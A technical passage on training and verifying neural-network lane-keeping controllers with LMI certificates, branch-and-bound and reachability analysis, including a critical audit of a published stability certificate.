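So far, the solver has searched for a certificate for a steering policy with fixed weights. It found one for the 64-neuron policy, even though that policy was not trained to be certifiable. A more dependable approach is to include the LMI in training, so that the weights and the certificate are developed together.

### Why certification after training often fails

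Sometimes the trained policy is unstable. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, trained networks to balance a pendulum, with a reward that penalised only control effort. The two networks trained without constraints learned to output zero, which uses no control effort but lets the pendulum fall.

Imitating a stable expert can also produce an unstable policy. Havens and Hu (2021), in *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, fitted linear policies to 5 to 50 noisy demonstrations on ten random systems, each with four states and two inputs. When the experts were stable but had little margin, plain fitting frequently produced unstable policies. Fitting under an LMI constraint produced a stable policy every time.

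In other cases the policy is stable, but the bounds on it are too loose for a proof. For example, doubling the first-layer weights of a network with two tanh layers and halving its second-layer weights leaves its steering unchanged for small errors. But the same car states now produce first-layer inputs twice as large. If those inputs ranged over ±0.6 before, they now range over ±1.2, and the lower slope of the sector falls from 0.90 to 0.69. This makes the sector three times as wide, and ordinary training does little to prevent it.

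The obstacle to training with the LMI is that it is linear in the Lyapunov matrix $P$ and the multipliers only while the weights are fixed. Once the weights are unknown too, the unknowns multiply each other and the solutions no longer form a convex set. For example, suppose a system's next state is $Kx$, and the designer can choose $K$ freely. Both of these choices are stable, with all eigenvalues at 0.5:

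$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5, so it is unstable.

### A change of variables

For a linear policy $u=Kx$, control engineers have long had a way around this, which Havens and Hu use. The Lyapunov condition is

$$(A+BK)^\top P(A+BK)\prec P .$$

Replace the unknowns $P$ and $K$ with $Q=P^{-1}$ and $L=KQ$. The condition is then equivalent to

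$$\begin{pmatrix}Q&AQ+BL\\(AQ+BL)^\top&Q\end{pmatrix}\succ0,$$

which is linear in $Q$ and $L$. After solving it, the designer recovers the policy as $K=LQ^{-1}$.

In their imitation-learning paper, Yin and colleagues extend this to neural policies by means of a loop transformation. It splits each activation function into a straight line through the middle of its sector and a remainder. For a sector with slopes $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

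$$w=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,v+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,z,\qquad |z|\le|v| .$$

In the one-state toy car from the first section, steering removes between half and all of the offset $x$ at each step. The split writes this as $w=0.75x+0.25z$ with $|z|\le|x|$, so the next offset is $0.25x-0.25z$, whose magnitude is at most half of $|x|$. The transformation only rewrites the bound, so a bound that allows zero steering still can't prove that the offset shrinks. Some earlier training methods set the lower slope to zero to obtain convex constraints, which Yin and colleagues consider too coarse.

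After the split, a new matrix $\tilde N$ maps the car state and the remainders $z$ to the command and the tanh inputs. Let $M$ combine $\tilde N$ with the car model, so that it maps $(x,z)$ to the next car state and the tanh inputs. With the multipliers on the diagonal of $\Lambda$, the Lyapunov condition becomes

$$M^\top\begin{pmatrix}P&0\\0&\Lambda\end{pmatrix}M\prec\begin{pmatrix}P&0\\0&\Lambda\end{pmatrix}.$$

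This has the same form as the linear condition, so the same substitution works, with $Q$ now containing $P^{-1}$ and $\Lambda^{-1}$, and $L=\tilde NQ$.

One nonlinear link remains. The matrix $\tilde N$ depends on the network's weights $N$ through a complicated function $f$, which also involves the sector slopes, and those change with the weights. The training therefore keeps two sets of unknowns and pulls them together:

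1. Hold $Q$ and $L$ fixed, and use gradient descent on the weights to match the expert and reduce the mismatch $f(N)Q-L$.
2. Hold the weights fixed, and solve a convex problem for the $Q$ and $L$ that satisfy the LMIs, give a large certified region and keep the mismatch small.
3. Add the remaining mismatch to a running total, which adjusts the penalty in the next round.

This scheme is called the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Yin and colleagues warn that it may not reach the best solution, because the imitation error and the link between the two sets are not convex. The second step also becomes slow for large networks. They estimate that its computing time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. A car policy with 20 tanh functions has 534 unknowns and one with 64 has 4,494, so the second step would take roughly 600 times as long for the larger network.

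### The 2020 imitation experiment

Yin and colleagues tested this on the lateral error model for a straight road. The expert was a predictive controller that planned five steps ahead and kept its commands within 30 degrees. The network had two layers of ten tanh units. The certified region had to fit in a box that limited the offset to ±2 m, its rate to ±5 m/s, the heading error to ±1 rad and its rate to ±5 rad/s. The tanh intervals came from the same box.

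They trained two policies, giving the size of the region five times as much weight in the second. The determinant of $P^{-1}$ was 543 for the first and 663 for the second, so the second region has about 10% more volume. The largest ellipsoid that fits in the box has a determinant of $2^2\times5^2\times1^2\times5^2=2{,}500$, so the two regions have 47% and 51% of its volume. The earlier analysis of the 64-neuron policy had no such box, so its much larger determinants are not comparable. However, the second policy followed the expert less closely in simulation than the first. Both policies took about 0.01 seconds to run 500 simulated steps, compared with 0.38 seconds for the expert.

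Yin and colleagues stopped each run after 20 rounds, before the two sets of unknowns agreed. The Frobenius norm of the remaining difference between $f(N)$ and $LQ^{-1}$ was 0.14 for the first policy and 0.08 for the second. The LMIs hold for $LQ^{-1}$, but the car would run the network with weights $N$.

Whether the total difference of 0.14 is small depends on how it is distributed over the 504 entries. The two-neuron network from earlier steers by about 0.149 radians per metre of offset, so if the whole difference fell on an entry like that one, it would nearly cancel the correction for offset. The difference is more likely to be spread over many entries, but the total alone does not guarantee this.

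Rechecking the trained policy means freezing its final weights, recomputing the sectors and solving the ordinary LMIs from the section on the certified region. With 20 tanh functions and no other uncertain blocks, these LMIs have only 30 unknowns. The recheck may confirm the region, give a smaller one or fail to certify any. It should also include the 10% steering error, which Yin and colleagues left out of training because the convex condition can handle only some kinds of uncertainty.

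### Projection onto certified policies

Projection avoids this mismatch by correcting the weights themselves during training. Junnarkar and colleagues use it in their work on stability margins. After each reinforcement-learning step, a solver checks whether the new weights have a certificate for the required disk margin, which is the range of combined gain and phase errors the loop must tolerate. If they don't, the program replaces them with nearby weights that do before training continues.

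Finding the closest certifiable weights is a nonconvex problem, so the projection has two stages. The first uses a change of variables to find a certifiable controller near the current one, and keeps its Lyapunov matrix and activation multipliers. The second holds these fixed and finds the weights satisfying the LMI that are closest to the trained ones.

They tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible rod. The required disk margin was 0.353, which guarantees margins of at least 3 dB in gain and 20 degrees in phase. The reward favoured small deviations and small forces, and had a maximum of 4,000. Two unconstrained networks scored about 3,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee about 1,500. The network with the guarantee therefore made up about half of the difference between the linear controller and the unconstrained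 networks.

The guarantee applies to a simplified model that has a rigid rod and omits the simulation's 20 N limit on force. The margin partly covers that limit because it allows any gain down to 0.70, and cutting a 28 N command to 20 N is equivalent to a gain of about 0.71.

The LMI can use the global sector from 0 to 1 because these controllers have a linear path from the measurements to the command, alongside the tanh functions. That sector includes the case where every tanh output is zero. Even then, the linear path brings the cart back, which matters because neither the rigid cart nor the car would return by itself.

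Junnarkar and colleagues report in their dissipativity paper that, for a large network, doubling the number of activation functions multiplies the computation for the check by about 16 and for the projection by about 64. Projecting less often saves time but can worsen the result. In the pendulum test, the average cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 with a projection at every training step to 0.05 with one every five steps and 0.23 with one every twenty. Larger networks also trained less reliably. The cost was close to zero with 8 activation functions and 0.27 with 32.

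Their LMIs are for continuous time, but the simulated controller updated its command in steps. The paper notes that the guarantee therefore doesn't strictly hold even in the simulation. For a car that updates its steering command every 0.02 seconds, writing the LMIs for the sampled model is safer, and the lane-keeping analysis does this.

### Penalties and barriers

An option that takes less computation is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the LMI matrix has a positive eigenvalue, which requires no LMI solver during training. In the pendulum test of Junnarkar and colleagues, this worked about as well as projection early on and was steadier later, but its results varied between examples. They tried four penalty weights and kept the smallest for which the final controller satisfied the LMI. The penalty only encourages stability, so the guarantee comes from the final LMI check.

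Training with a penalty makes it practical to certify larger networks. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained neural observers, which estimate states and disturbances that the sensors don't measure. On an aircraft model, a direct LMI solver took under a second with 9 neurons, but returned "infeasible" with 128 and failed with 576. Gradient descent on an eigenvalue penalty found a certified observer with 576 neurons in 2,210 seconds. Training first on a simpler condition at sampled points cut the total to 895 seconds. The sampled stage alone took 100 seconds, but the resulting observer had no certificate and its estimation error was more than four times as large.

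*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) trains a network to output the certificate itself for a whole family of systems. For lane keeping, this might mean one Lyapunov matrix for each speed. A network trained with penalties can violate the LMI on cases it has not seen, so the paper adds a final layer that corrects the output. The layer alternates between making the matrix consistent with the LMI's unknowns and setting negative eigenvalues to zero. Repeating these steps converges to a valid solution, but a computer has to stop after finitely many rounds. The last step enforces only consistency, so the eigenvalues are still worth checking.

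A barrier is a stricter kind of penalty. Training starts from weights that satisfy the LMI, and the barrier grows without limit as the weights approach violating it. The LMI holds when the largest eigenvalue of its matrix, $\lambda_{\max}$, is negative, and the barrier is $-\log(-\lambda_{\max})$. Vu and colleagues use this barrier to train a controller for a small car.

### Imitating predictive control on a small car

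Vu and colleagues use a training loss that combines the barrier with two measures of how well the network imitates an expert, which in their experiment is a predictive controller with a ten-step horizon. The first measure is the difference in steering angle. The second, called exact-Q, is the increase in total cost when the expert must start with the network's command and then plans the remaining steps as well as it can. A one-degree error therefore counts for more when correcting it adds more to that cost. If an ordinary training step breaks the LMI, a projection or further barrier training is used to search for weights that satisfy it. If that fails, the last certified policy stays in use.

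Training also uses dataset aggregation (DAgger) to reduce the policy's drift away from the expert's examples. While the learned policy drives, the expert computes what it would have done in the states the policy reaches, and these examples are added to the training set. Only policies that pass the LMI are supposed to drive. The expert also supervises these drives and takes over when predefined conditions are violated.

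The car followed an indoor track at 0.15 m/s and detected the lane with a camera. An external camera system measured the car's true position. The network had two layers of 32 tanh units, and the steering limit was 28 degrees. The combined policy uses both imitation measures and the barrier.

| Controller | Lateral error (RMS) | Average difference from expert's steering | Steering change per step (RMS) | Reported LMI margin |
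|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller (expert) | 4.15 cm | | 6.4° | |
| Steering imitation | 5.65 cm | 3.21° | 0.6° | 0.0214 |
| Steering imitation, with DAgger | 4.66 cm | 1.82° | 1.1° | 0.0249 |
| Exact-Q | 5.58 cm | 2.78° | 0.8° | 0.0278 |
| Exact-Q, with DAgger | 3.94 cm | 2.61° | 1.4° | 0.0307 |
| Combined | 4.30 cm | 2.89° | 7.7° | 0.0316 |
| Combined, with DAgger | 3.88 cm | 2.31° | 2.0° | 0.0362 |

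DAgger reduced the lateral error of all three policies. The best policy had a slightly lower lateral error than its expert, but the difference is under 3 mm and the paper does not report how much results varied over repeated runs. The heading error was about 15 degrees for every controller, including the expert, so the training method hardly affected it. Without DAgger, the combined policy changed its steering by 7.7 degrees per 20-millisecond step, or nearly 400 degrees per second, which may be too fast for a real steering mechanism.

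The margin in the last column is $-\lambda_{\max}$, so a positive margin means the LMI holds. Vu and colleagues treat a larger margin as better, but multiplying $P$ and all the multipliers by ten also multiplies the margin by ten without changing the policy. The published equations don't fix the scale of $P$ and the multipliers, so the margins can't be used to rank the policies. The barrier has the same weakness, because training can lower it just by increasing that scale.

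### Auditing the 2026 certificate

A recheck should first compare the network in the theorem with the one that drove the car. The theorem of Vu and colleagues assumes that the policy reads the four states of the lateral error model. The deployed network has eight inputs: the offset, the heading error, four values of road curvature, the speed and the previous steering command. It doesn't receive the model's two error rates. Its first weight matrix therefore has eight columns instead of the four in the theorem.

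This gap can be closed for a straight road at constant speed. Of the eight inputs, only the offset, the heading error and the previous command then vary. The previous command becomes a fifth state, the speed acts as a constant bias, and the columns for the two error rates are zero. A policy can work without the error rates, as the two-neuron network does. But this five-state loop needs a different LMI, which the paper does not give.

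The LMI also leaves out the steering limit of 28 degrees and the curvature, which are both part of the real loop. The derivation subtracts the network's output at zero error without requiring that output to be zero. If the network steers by one degree when the car is centred, the car will not settle at the centre.

A more basic problem is that the LMI cannot hold as printed. In the notation used here, it requires

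$$V(x^+)-V(x)+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,w_i(v_i-w_i)<0$$

for every combination of car state $x$ and tanh outputs $w$ except all zeros. The sum is the constraint for the global sector, with slopes of 0 and 1. The paper also states that the policy has no direct linear path from the state to the command.

Now test it with an offset of one metre, all other states zero and every $w_i$ zero:

1. With no tanh output and no linear path, the steering command is zero.
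2. A car that is parallel to its lane with its wheels straight keeps its offset, so $x^+=x$ and $V(x^+)-V(x)=0$.
3. Every term of the sum contains $w_i$, so the sum is zero.

The left side is exactly zero, but the LMI requires it to be negative. This holds for any weights, speed, $P$ and $\lambda_i$. The same problem appears in the matrix's first diagonal entry, which is $P_{11}-P_{11}=0$, whereas every diagonal entry of a negative definite matrix is negative. The largest eigenvalue of the printed matrix is therefore at least zero, but the paper reports values between −0.0214 and −0.0362 for its six policies.

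The physical reason is that the global sector allows zero steering, which is why it was ruled out for the car in the section on steering saturation. A solution would also imply exponential convergence from every starting state, which a network with bounded commands cannot achieve for this car.

### What could reconcile the numbers

The reported eigenvalues must come from a different matrix or from a mistake in the computation. The simplest explanation would be that the program used local sectors with a positive lower slope $\alpha$. Each neuron's sector term is then $\lambda_i(w_i-\alpha_iv_i)(v_i-w_i)$, up to a constant factor. In the test above, this term equals $-\lambda_i\alpha_iv_i^2$, which is negative for any first-layer neuron that responds to the offset. For the two-neuron network with first-layer inputs within ±0.6, the left side is $-0.081\lambda_1-0.009\lambda_2$ instead of zero.

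This removes the contradiction, though the LMI could still fail for other combinations of states and outputs. It would also make the claim local. The paper would then have to state the intervals for the tanh inputs and give an ellipsoid of starting states from which those inputs stay within the intervals, but it gives neither.

The policy may instead include a linear term, so that $u=Kx+\pi(x)$. The car then steers back even when every tanh output is zero, and the global sector can work if $Kx$ alone stabilises the car. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* uses a controller of this form, adding a linear term in the measurements and a constant to the activation outputs. But Vu and colleagues set the linear term to zero in their equations, and the architecture they list has no linear path. Feeding the previous command back into the network does not create one, because that input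 also passes through the tanh functions.

Alternatively, the program may have used a different car model, such as one in which the offset slowly decays by itself. The eigenvalues could then be negative, but they would not apply to a real car.

The driving results don't depend on any of this. They show that small networks can replace a predictive controller on a real vehicle, with its camera and steering motor, and stay within about 4 to 6 cm of the path on average. They also support using DAgger. They are weaker evidence for the barrier, because the combined policy also differs from the others in its imitation loss.

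The results also provide little evidence about other starting states or higher speeds. The car moves 3 mm between commands at 0.15 m/s, but would move 56 cm at 28 m/s. If the LMI did not hold, the safety of the data collection depended on the low speed and the supervising expert.

### A short recheck list

All three methods change the weights during training, so the final weights need a check of their own. For a lane-keeping policy, it can follow these steps:

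1. **Freeze the weights.** Use the exact numbers that the car's computer will run, after any rounding.
2. **Match the inputs.** List everything the network reads. Each input must be a state in the LMI, an outside input with a stated bound, or a constant.
3. **Match the loop.** Use the car's speed and sampling period, and include the steering limit and the steering error.
4. **Check the equilibrium.** On a straight road, zero error must produce a zero command.
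5. **Recompute the sectors** from the frozen weights. Without a linear path that stabilises the car, the lower slopes must be positive.
6. **Try a pure offset.** Set every other state and all activation outputs to zero. If the left side of the LMI is not negative, no solver can find a valid certificate.
7. **Solve again with the weights fixed.** Look for a new $P$ and new multipliers, and check the signs in exact arithmetic.
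8. **Simulate from the edge of the certified region.** If a run that meets all the assumptions diverges, the model, the code or the certificate contains an error.

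## Using other verifiers when the certified region is too small

A policy can pass all these checks and still have a certified region too small to be useful. Simulating cars that start just outside the ellipsoid helps to find the cause. If they diverge, the problem is the policy, and no verifier will help. If they all return, the bounds are probably too loose, and a different kind of proof may certify a larger region.

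The LMIs are most conservative when the region is large, because every sector bound is then looser. Nonlinear tyre forces also need wide sectors, and in a deep network the overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

An engineer may only want to know whether the car stays in its lane for the five seconds after lane keeping takes over. Answering this does not require a proof of convergence, and a region of attraction is not enough to answer it, because the car can leave its lane before it converges.

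### Splitting the state space

A branch-and-bound verifier divides the state space into small boxes and bounds the network's actual formula on each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply one such verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, to control problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN finished first of seven tools in the competition that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

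The user supplies a box $\mathcal B$ of states, a Lyapunov function $V$ and a threshold $\rho$. The program then tries to prove that every $x$ in the box satisfies

$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\bigl(V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x^+\in\mathcal B\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. If it succeeds, every state in the box with $V<\rho$ converges to the equilibrium. The condition $x^+\in\mathcal B$ stops the car from jumping out of the box in one step.

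$V$ no longer has to be quadratic. It can be another neural network, trained together with the policy or, if the policy's weights are frozen, on its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use

$$V(x)=|\phi(x)-\phi(x_*)|+\lVert(\varepsilon I+R^\top R)(x-x_*)\rVert_1,$$

where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ is a trained matrix and the last term adds up absolute values. This function is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else for any weights, so the program only has to check that it decreases. Its level sets can have corners and dents that an ellipsoid cannot follow.

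The check has three stages:

1. Search for a counterexample by following the gradient of the violation from many starting points. If the search finds one, stop.
2. Enclose each operation in the formula between two linear functions, and combine these from the output back to the input. The result is a linear bound on the whole condition, whose worst value over a box is easy to compute.
3. Wherever the bound is inconclusive, halve the box and try again. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

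The linear bounds preserve how the next state depends on the current one. In the scalar loop from earlier, $x^+=1.1x+\operatorname{sat}(-0.5x)$ with a limit of 0.5, the next state lies between 1.7 and 2.8 when $x$ is between 2 and 3. Subtracting the interval for $x$ from the interval for $x^+$ gives a change between −1.3 and +0.8, which is too wide to show that $V=|x|$ decreases. The linear bound keeps the formula $x^+-x=0.1x-0.5$, which lies between −0.3 and −0.2, so $V$ decreases.

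### Saturation without a sector

Alpha-beta-CROWN includes saturation as a standard operation called hardtanh, which consists of three straight pieces. In the same example, every command for $x$ between 2 and 3 exceeds the steering limit, so the correction is always −0.5 and the bound is exact. Only boxes that straddle the limit need an approximation. For $x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, the upper bound is the straight line between the endpoints, which is off by at most 0.05. Splitting the box at $x = 1$ removes this error.

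With four states, this can recover much of what the sector bound loses, because the steering applies the full commanded angle in a box of states where the commands are small.

The Magic Formula, a widely used nonlinear tyre model, could replace the linear tyre law just as easily, because it is built from sines and arctangents, which the program accepts.

An analyst who already has a quadratic certificate can first try keeping its matrix $P$ and using the program to verify a larger ellipsoid, such as $x^\top Px<2$. Unlike testing sampled points, verification also covers the states between them.

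A failed run is also more informative than an infeasible LMI, because the program may return a state at which $V$ fails to decrease. That state rules out this $V$ at this threshold, but the policy may still be stable. If the program runs out of time first, it returns "unknown".

These verifiers are weaker close to the equilibrium, where $V$ and its change both approach zero and small errors in the bounds matter. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* therefore excludes from verification a small set around the equilibrium, less than 0.1% of the region in its examples, and proves that every trajectory enters this set and stays there. An LMI certificate for the same loop could complete the proof of convergence if its ellipsoid contains the set.

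Branch-and-bound proofs are also harder to recheck than LMI certificates. A computer can test the few matrices of an LMI certificate in exact fractions, but a branch-and-bound proof may consist of tens of thousands of bounds computed in rounded arithmetic. Some tools account for the rounding, and PyRAT, which finished third, does so explicitly, according to the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collect.

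### A path-tracking example

Shi and colleagues test their method on a vehicle that follows a circle of 10 m radius at 2 m/s, with a new command every 0.05 seconds. The two states are the distance from the path and the heading error, and the box allows up to 3 m and 3 radians either way. The policy has four layers, with eight ReLU units in each hidden layer. They call the two steering limits large and small torque, but the input acts like the tangent of a wheel angle, so the limits correspond to wheel angles of about 40 and 27 degrees.

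| | Limit of about 40° | Limit of about 27° |
|---|---|---|
| Verified area (m·rad) | 20.79 | 14.03 |
| Share of the box | 58% | 39% |
| Training time | 3.3 min | 14.9 min |
| Verification time | 19.2 s | 17.2 s |
| Verification time, reusing boxes from training | 3.0 s | 3.6 s |

The earlier *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) verified regions with areas of 18.27 and 10.53 in 39 and 34 seconds. It trained on individual counterexamples, whereas Shi and colleagues train on the verifier's bounds, which makes the finished network easier to verify. Whenever a box fails during training, they split it, and the verifier can later start from the smaller boxes. For the larger limit, training ended with 596,100 boxes, 98.4% of which already passed.

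*Two-Stage Learning* reports much larger areas for path tracking, 122.0 and 73.8 on average, using a continuous-time model and a smooth tanh limit on the steering. Verification took under four seconds in each case, compared with 114 and 142 seconds for dReal, an SMT solver. But an area of 122 is hard to interpret for a car. Even if the region covered every possible heading, its width in offset would average 19 m, almost the diameter of the circle.

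The model is also flawed, because its equation for the heading error, as printed in both papers, subtracts a speed from the radius of the path when geometrically it should subtract the offset. The results are therefore better evidence about the verifiers than about a real vehicle.

Each of these certificates covers one constant curvature. On this circle the wheels must stay turned by about 5.7 degrees, so the policy must output that angle at zero error. *Two-Stage Learning* found that the code of an earlier method forced the command to zero at zero error, so the supposedly stabilised state was not an equilibrium.

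To cover a range of curvatures, the analyst can add the curvature to the box as another input. Li and colleagues give the condition for any disturbance with a limit at each step:

$$V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)+\psi(w),\qquad \psi(w)\le\kappa\rho .$$

The disturbance $w$ then cannot push $V$ above $\rho$. This is the invariant-ellipsoid argument from the section on curved roads, except that $V$ can have any shape.

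The number of boxes grows with each extra dimension. Halving every side of a box produces 4 boxes in two dimensions, 16 in four and 64 in six. The verifier of Shi and colleagues visited 60,079 boxes for path tracking with the larger limit, 154 million for a drone with six states, and 2.7 billion for one with eight.

The lateral error model has four states, the same number as a cart balancing a pole. Shi and colleagues verified a region for the cart in 68 seconds, or 2.7 seconds with the boxes from training. *Two-Stage Learning* verified a region more than 200 times as large for a similar cart, but this took 21 hours. The time for a four-state car model could fall anywhere in that range, depending on how large a region the engineer wants. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers say a new way of trimming boxes can cut the time for Lyapunov checks by more than half.

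### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis can show that the car stays in its lane for a limited time. It starts from a set of states, such as every offset up to 0.3 m with every heading error up to 2 degrees. For each time step, it computes a set that is certain to contain every state the car can reach. If every offset in the first 250 sets keeps the car within its lane, no car from the starting set leaves the lane in the first five seconds, or 140 m at 28 m/s. The result covers any swing on the way back to the centre, and the analysis can use the curvature of a specific road at each step.

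Overestimation can accumulate because each set also contains some states the car cannot reach, and the next set has to include everything that could follow from them. In the scalar loop, suppose $x$ starts between 0 and 0.9. Treating $1.1x$ and the correction $-0.5x$ as unrelated intervals puts the next state between −0.45 and 0.99, a range 60% wider than the starting one. The next state is actually $0.6x$, which lies between 0 and 0.54, so the range should have shrunk by 40%. After a few such steps the enclosure is too wide to be useful, even though the loop is stable.

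Taylor models slow this growth. They describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the error, so the two terms in the example partly cancel. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) uses them to enclose five seconds of motion, or 50 control steps, for a drone and a cart-pole. The polynomials need a function with derivatives, and a sharp cut-off has no derivative at the limit. The paper's drone model uses tanh for the thrust limit, so a command equal to the limit delivers only 76% of it. Using tanh for a car whose steering has a sharp cut-off would model a different steering system.

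In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) keep only the linear terms and a few of the quadratic ones so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. They report results for systems with up to 72 dimensions, far more than splitting the state space could handle. Their examples are pushing objects and flying drones, and they also note that errors can build up over long horizons.

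The analysis guarantees nothing after its time limit unless the last set lies inside a certified region. If it does, every car from the starting set converges, even if it started well outside the ellipsoid. With uncertain steering, the last set has to fit inside a smaller ellipsoid, because the steering mechanism is no longer at rest when the LMI certificate starts to apply.

Quan and colleagues give a lane-keeping example with a recurrent controller, though they enclose the trajectories with an LMI bound that the car updates as it drives. The training data covered speeds from 70 to 100 km/h. In a simulation on a road with new curvatures and added disturbances of up to 0.01 in each component, the offset stayed within the bound.

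The bound depends on the road's curvature through the rate at which the car must turn to follow the road, which is 0.028 rad/s on a bend of 1,000 m radius at 100 km/h. With their published settings, the bound on that bend, once it has settled, is at least 2.2 times as wide as on a straight. On a bend of 200 m radius it is about ten times as wide, which may be too loose to show that the car stays in its lane.

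### Uncertain speed, mass and tyres

In the slip-free vehicle model of Quan and colleagues, speed multiplies some of the terms. They write speed as a nominal value plus an unknown deviation, and collect the deviation in a block with a gain of at most 1, much like the steering error. Covering 70 to 100 km/h would take a nominal speed of 85 km/h and a deviation of up to 15 km/h. The block's constraint is somewhat loose because it lets the affected terms deviate independently, even though they all share one speed.

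Speed also appears in denominators in the lateral error model, so the coefficient that damps sideways drift, for example, rises from 4.9 at 100 km/h to 7.0 at 70 km/h. Zhang and Xu's intervals can cover such changes, as well as tyre wear, which they mention as one use. For 64 neurons, and without saturation or steering error, the smallest of their less computationally demanding conditions replaces the thousands of matrices in the corner test with two, one of 76 rows and one of 72, along with the usual limits on the first-layer inputs.

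Branch-and-bound can treat speed as another dimension of the box. Every coefficient then depends on the same speed, so the proof doesn't have to cover impossible combinations of coefficients. If $V$ does not depend on speed, the proof also holds for a car whose speed changes at every step. Mass and tyre stiffness can be treated the same way, but each adds another dimension.

### Comparison with a trusted controller

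Another option is bounding how far the neural policy can deviate from a controller that engineers already trust. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares the uncertain system controlled by the network with a reference model of the desired closed loop. It uses the mean value theorem to write the difference between two network outputs as a gradient times the difference between the inputs. IQCs describe the uncertainty, which may include delays and unmodelled dynamics.

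The method produces one number for the total squared deviation and another for the peak deviation. For lane keeping, an engineer could add the peak deviation to the largest offset under a conventional controller and compare the sum with the lane's width. The analysis also allows any initial condition.

However, the peak bound grows with the total energy of the disturbance and the reference state, so on long bends it has the same weakness as the energy gain described in the section on curved roads. Zenati and Aouf test the method on a robot arm and a planetary lander, so its usefulness for steering is still unknown.

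### How the methods compare

| | LMIs with IQCs | Branch-and-bound | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering saturation | Sector bound | Exact except in boxes that straddle the limit | Exact in some methods, smooth substitute in others |
| Unknown steering dynamics | Any system within the gain bound | Needs a known number of states or a limit at each step | Same as branch-and-bound |
| Curvature | Constant, or any value up to a limit | Same, with an extra dimension for a range | A specific road, or a range at each step |
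| Scale | Copes with many states, less well with many neurons | Copes with large networks, but not many states | Up to 72 dimensions reported |
| Time horizon | Unlimited | Unlimited | Fixed, often a few seconds |

The second row is the main reason to keep using IQCs. A box needs a fixed number of dimensions, but the unknown steering block may have any number of internal states. Two more dimensions are enough if the steering mechanism is known to be a simple lag with an uncertain time constant, but that is a much stronger assumption.

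Treating the steering error as a disturbance with a limit at each step also fails, because the gain bound limits only a running sum of squared errors. After two seconds of commands at the 30-degree limit, that bound by itself permits a single error of $0.1\times30\times\sqrt{100}=30$ degrees. A verifier that checks one step at a time would have to allow an error that large at any step. The LMI avoids this by offsetting each error against earlier commands.

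The two approaches can work together. Instead of requiring $V$ to fall at every step, a branch-and-bound verifier could check

$$V(x^+)-V(x)+\lambda_\Delta\,(0.01p^2-q^2)\le0$$

for every state with $V\le\rho$ and every steering error $q$ in an interval, with the true network and the true saturation in the formula. The interval can be finite. Adding up this inequality over the earlier steps and using the hard IQC gives $q^2\le V_0/\lambda_\Delta+0.01p^2$. In the scalar loop with uncertain steering, where $V_0$ is at most 20.25 and $\lambda_\Delta=90$, the error can never exceed 0.48.

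This check would show that $V$ stays below its starting value, and a slightly stricter version would prove convergence. The check adds only one dimension to the box, however complicated the steering mechanism is. Li and colleagues say their method extends to disturbances whose sum over time is bounded, but they do not work out that case.

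## What a certificate guarantees for a car on the road

A certificate from any verifier is a conditional guarantee. For the 64-neuron policy of Yin and colleagues, it guarantees that the car converges to its line from every starting state in the certified region. This assumes that the road is straight and the car obeys the lateral error model at 28 m/s with the listed mass and tyre stiffnesses. It also assumes that the policy runs the certified weights and receives the exact state every 0.02 seconds. Finally, the steering mechanism must start from rest and add an error with a gain of at most 0.1 to a command cut off at 30 degrees.

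An ordinary drive breaks several of these conditions. Some breaches cost a few centimetres of lane and others remove the guarantee altogether.

### Staying between the lane markings

Even when every condition holds, convergence does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has $(3.5-1.8)/2=0.85$ m to spare on each side. In their imitation-learning paper, Yin and colleagues kept the certified region inside a box that allowed offsets of up to 2 m. At that offset, one side of the car would be 1.15 m over the line.

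The published determinants of $P^{-1}$, 543 and 663, show that both regions cross the line. Each determinant is at most the product of the squared distances that the ellipsoid reaches along the four axes. The box limits the distances other than offset to 5 m/s, 1 rad and 5 rad/s, so the two regions must reach at least 0.93 m and 1.03 m in offset.

The 2020 certificate had no box, and its determinant was $1.1\times10^6$. If the certified region stayed within 0.85 m of offset and 1 rad of heading error, it would have to include sideways speeds and rates of turn as extreme as 35 m/s and 35 rad/s. So either the region extends beyond the lane, or much of it consists of states that a car driving at 28 m/s will never reach.

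The remedy is a tighter version of the constraint that defines the box. It has the same form as the second LMI: for a row of numbers $H_i$ and a limit $h_i$, requiring $H_iP^{-1}H_i^\top\le h_i^2$ keeps $|H_ix|\le h_i$ everywhere in the ellipsoid. A limit of 0.85 m on the offset alone is not quite enough, because a car that points away from the lane direction needs more room. Suppose the bumpers are 1.9 m ahead of the centre of gravity and 2.6 m behind it. The two rows

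$$H_1=(1,\,0,\,1.9,\,0),\qquad H_2=(1,\,0,\,-2.6,\,0),\qquad h_1=h_2=0.85$$

then keep all four corners inside the lane. (They treat the heading error as a small angle, which errs on the safe side up to about 1 radian.) At a heading error of 2 degrees the rear corner needs 9 cm, which leaves 0.76 m for the offset.

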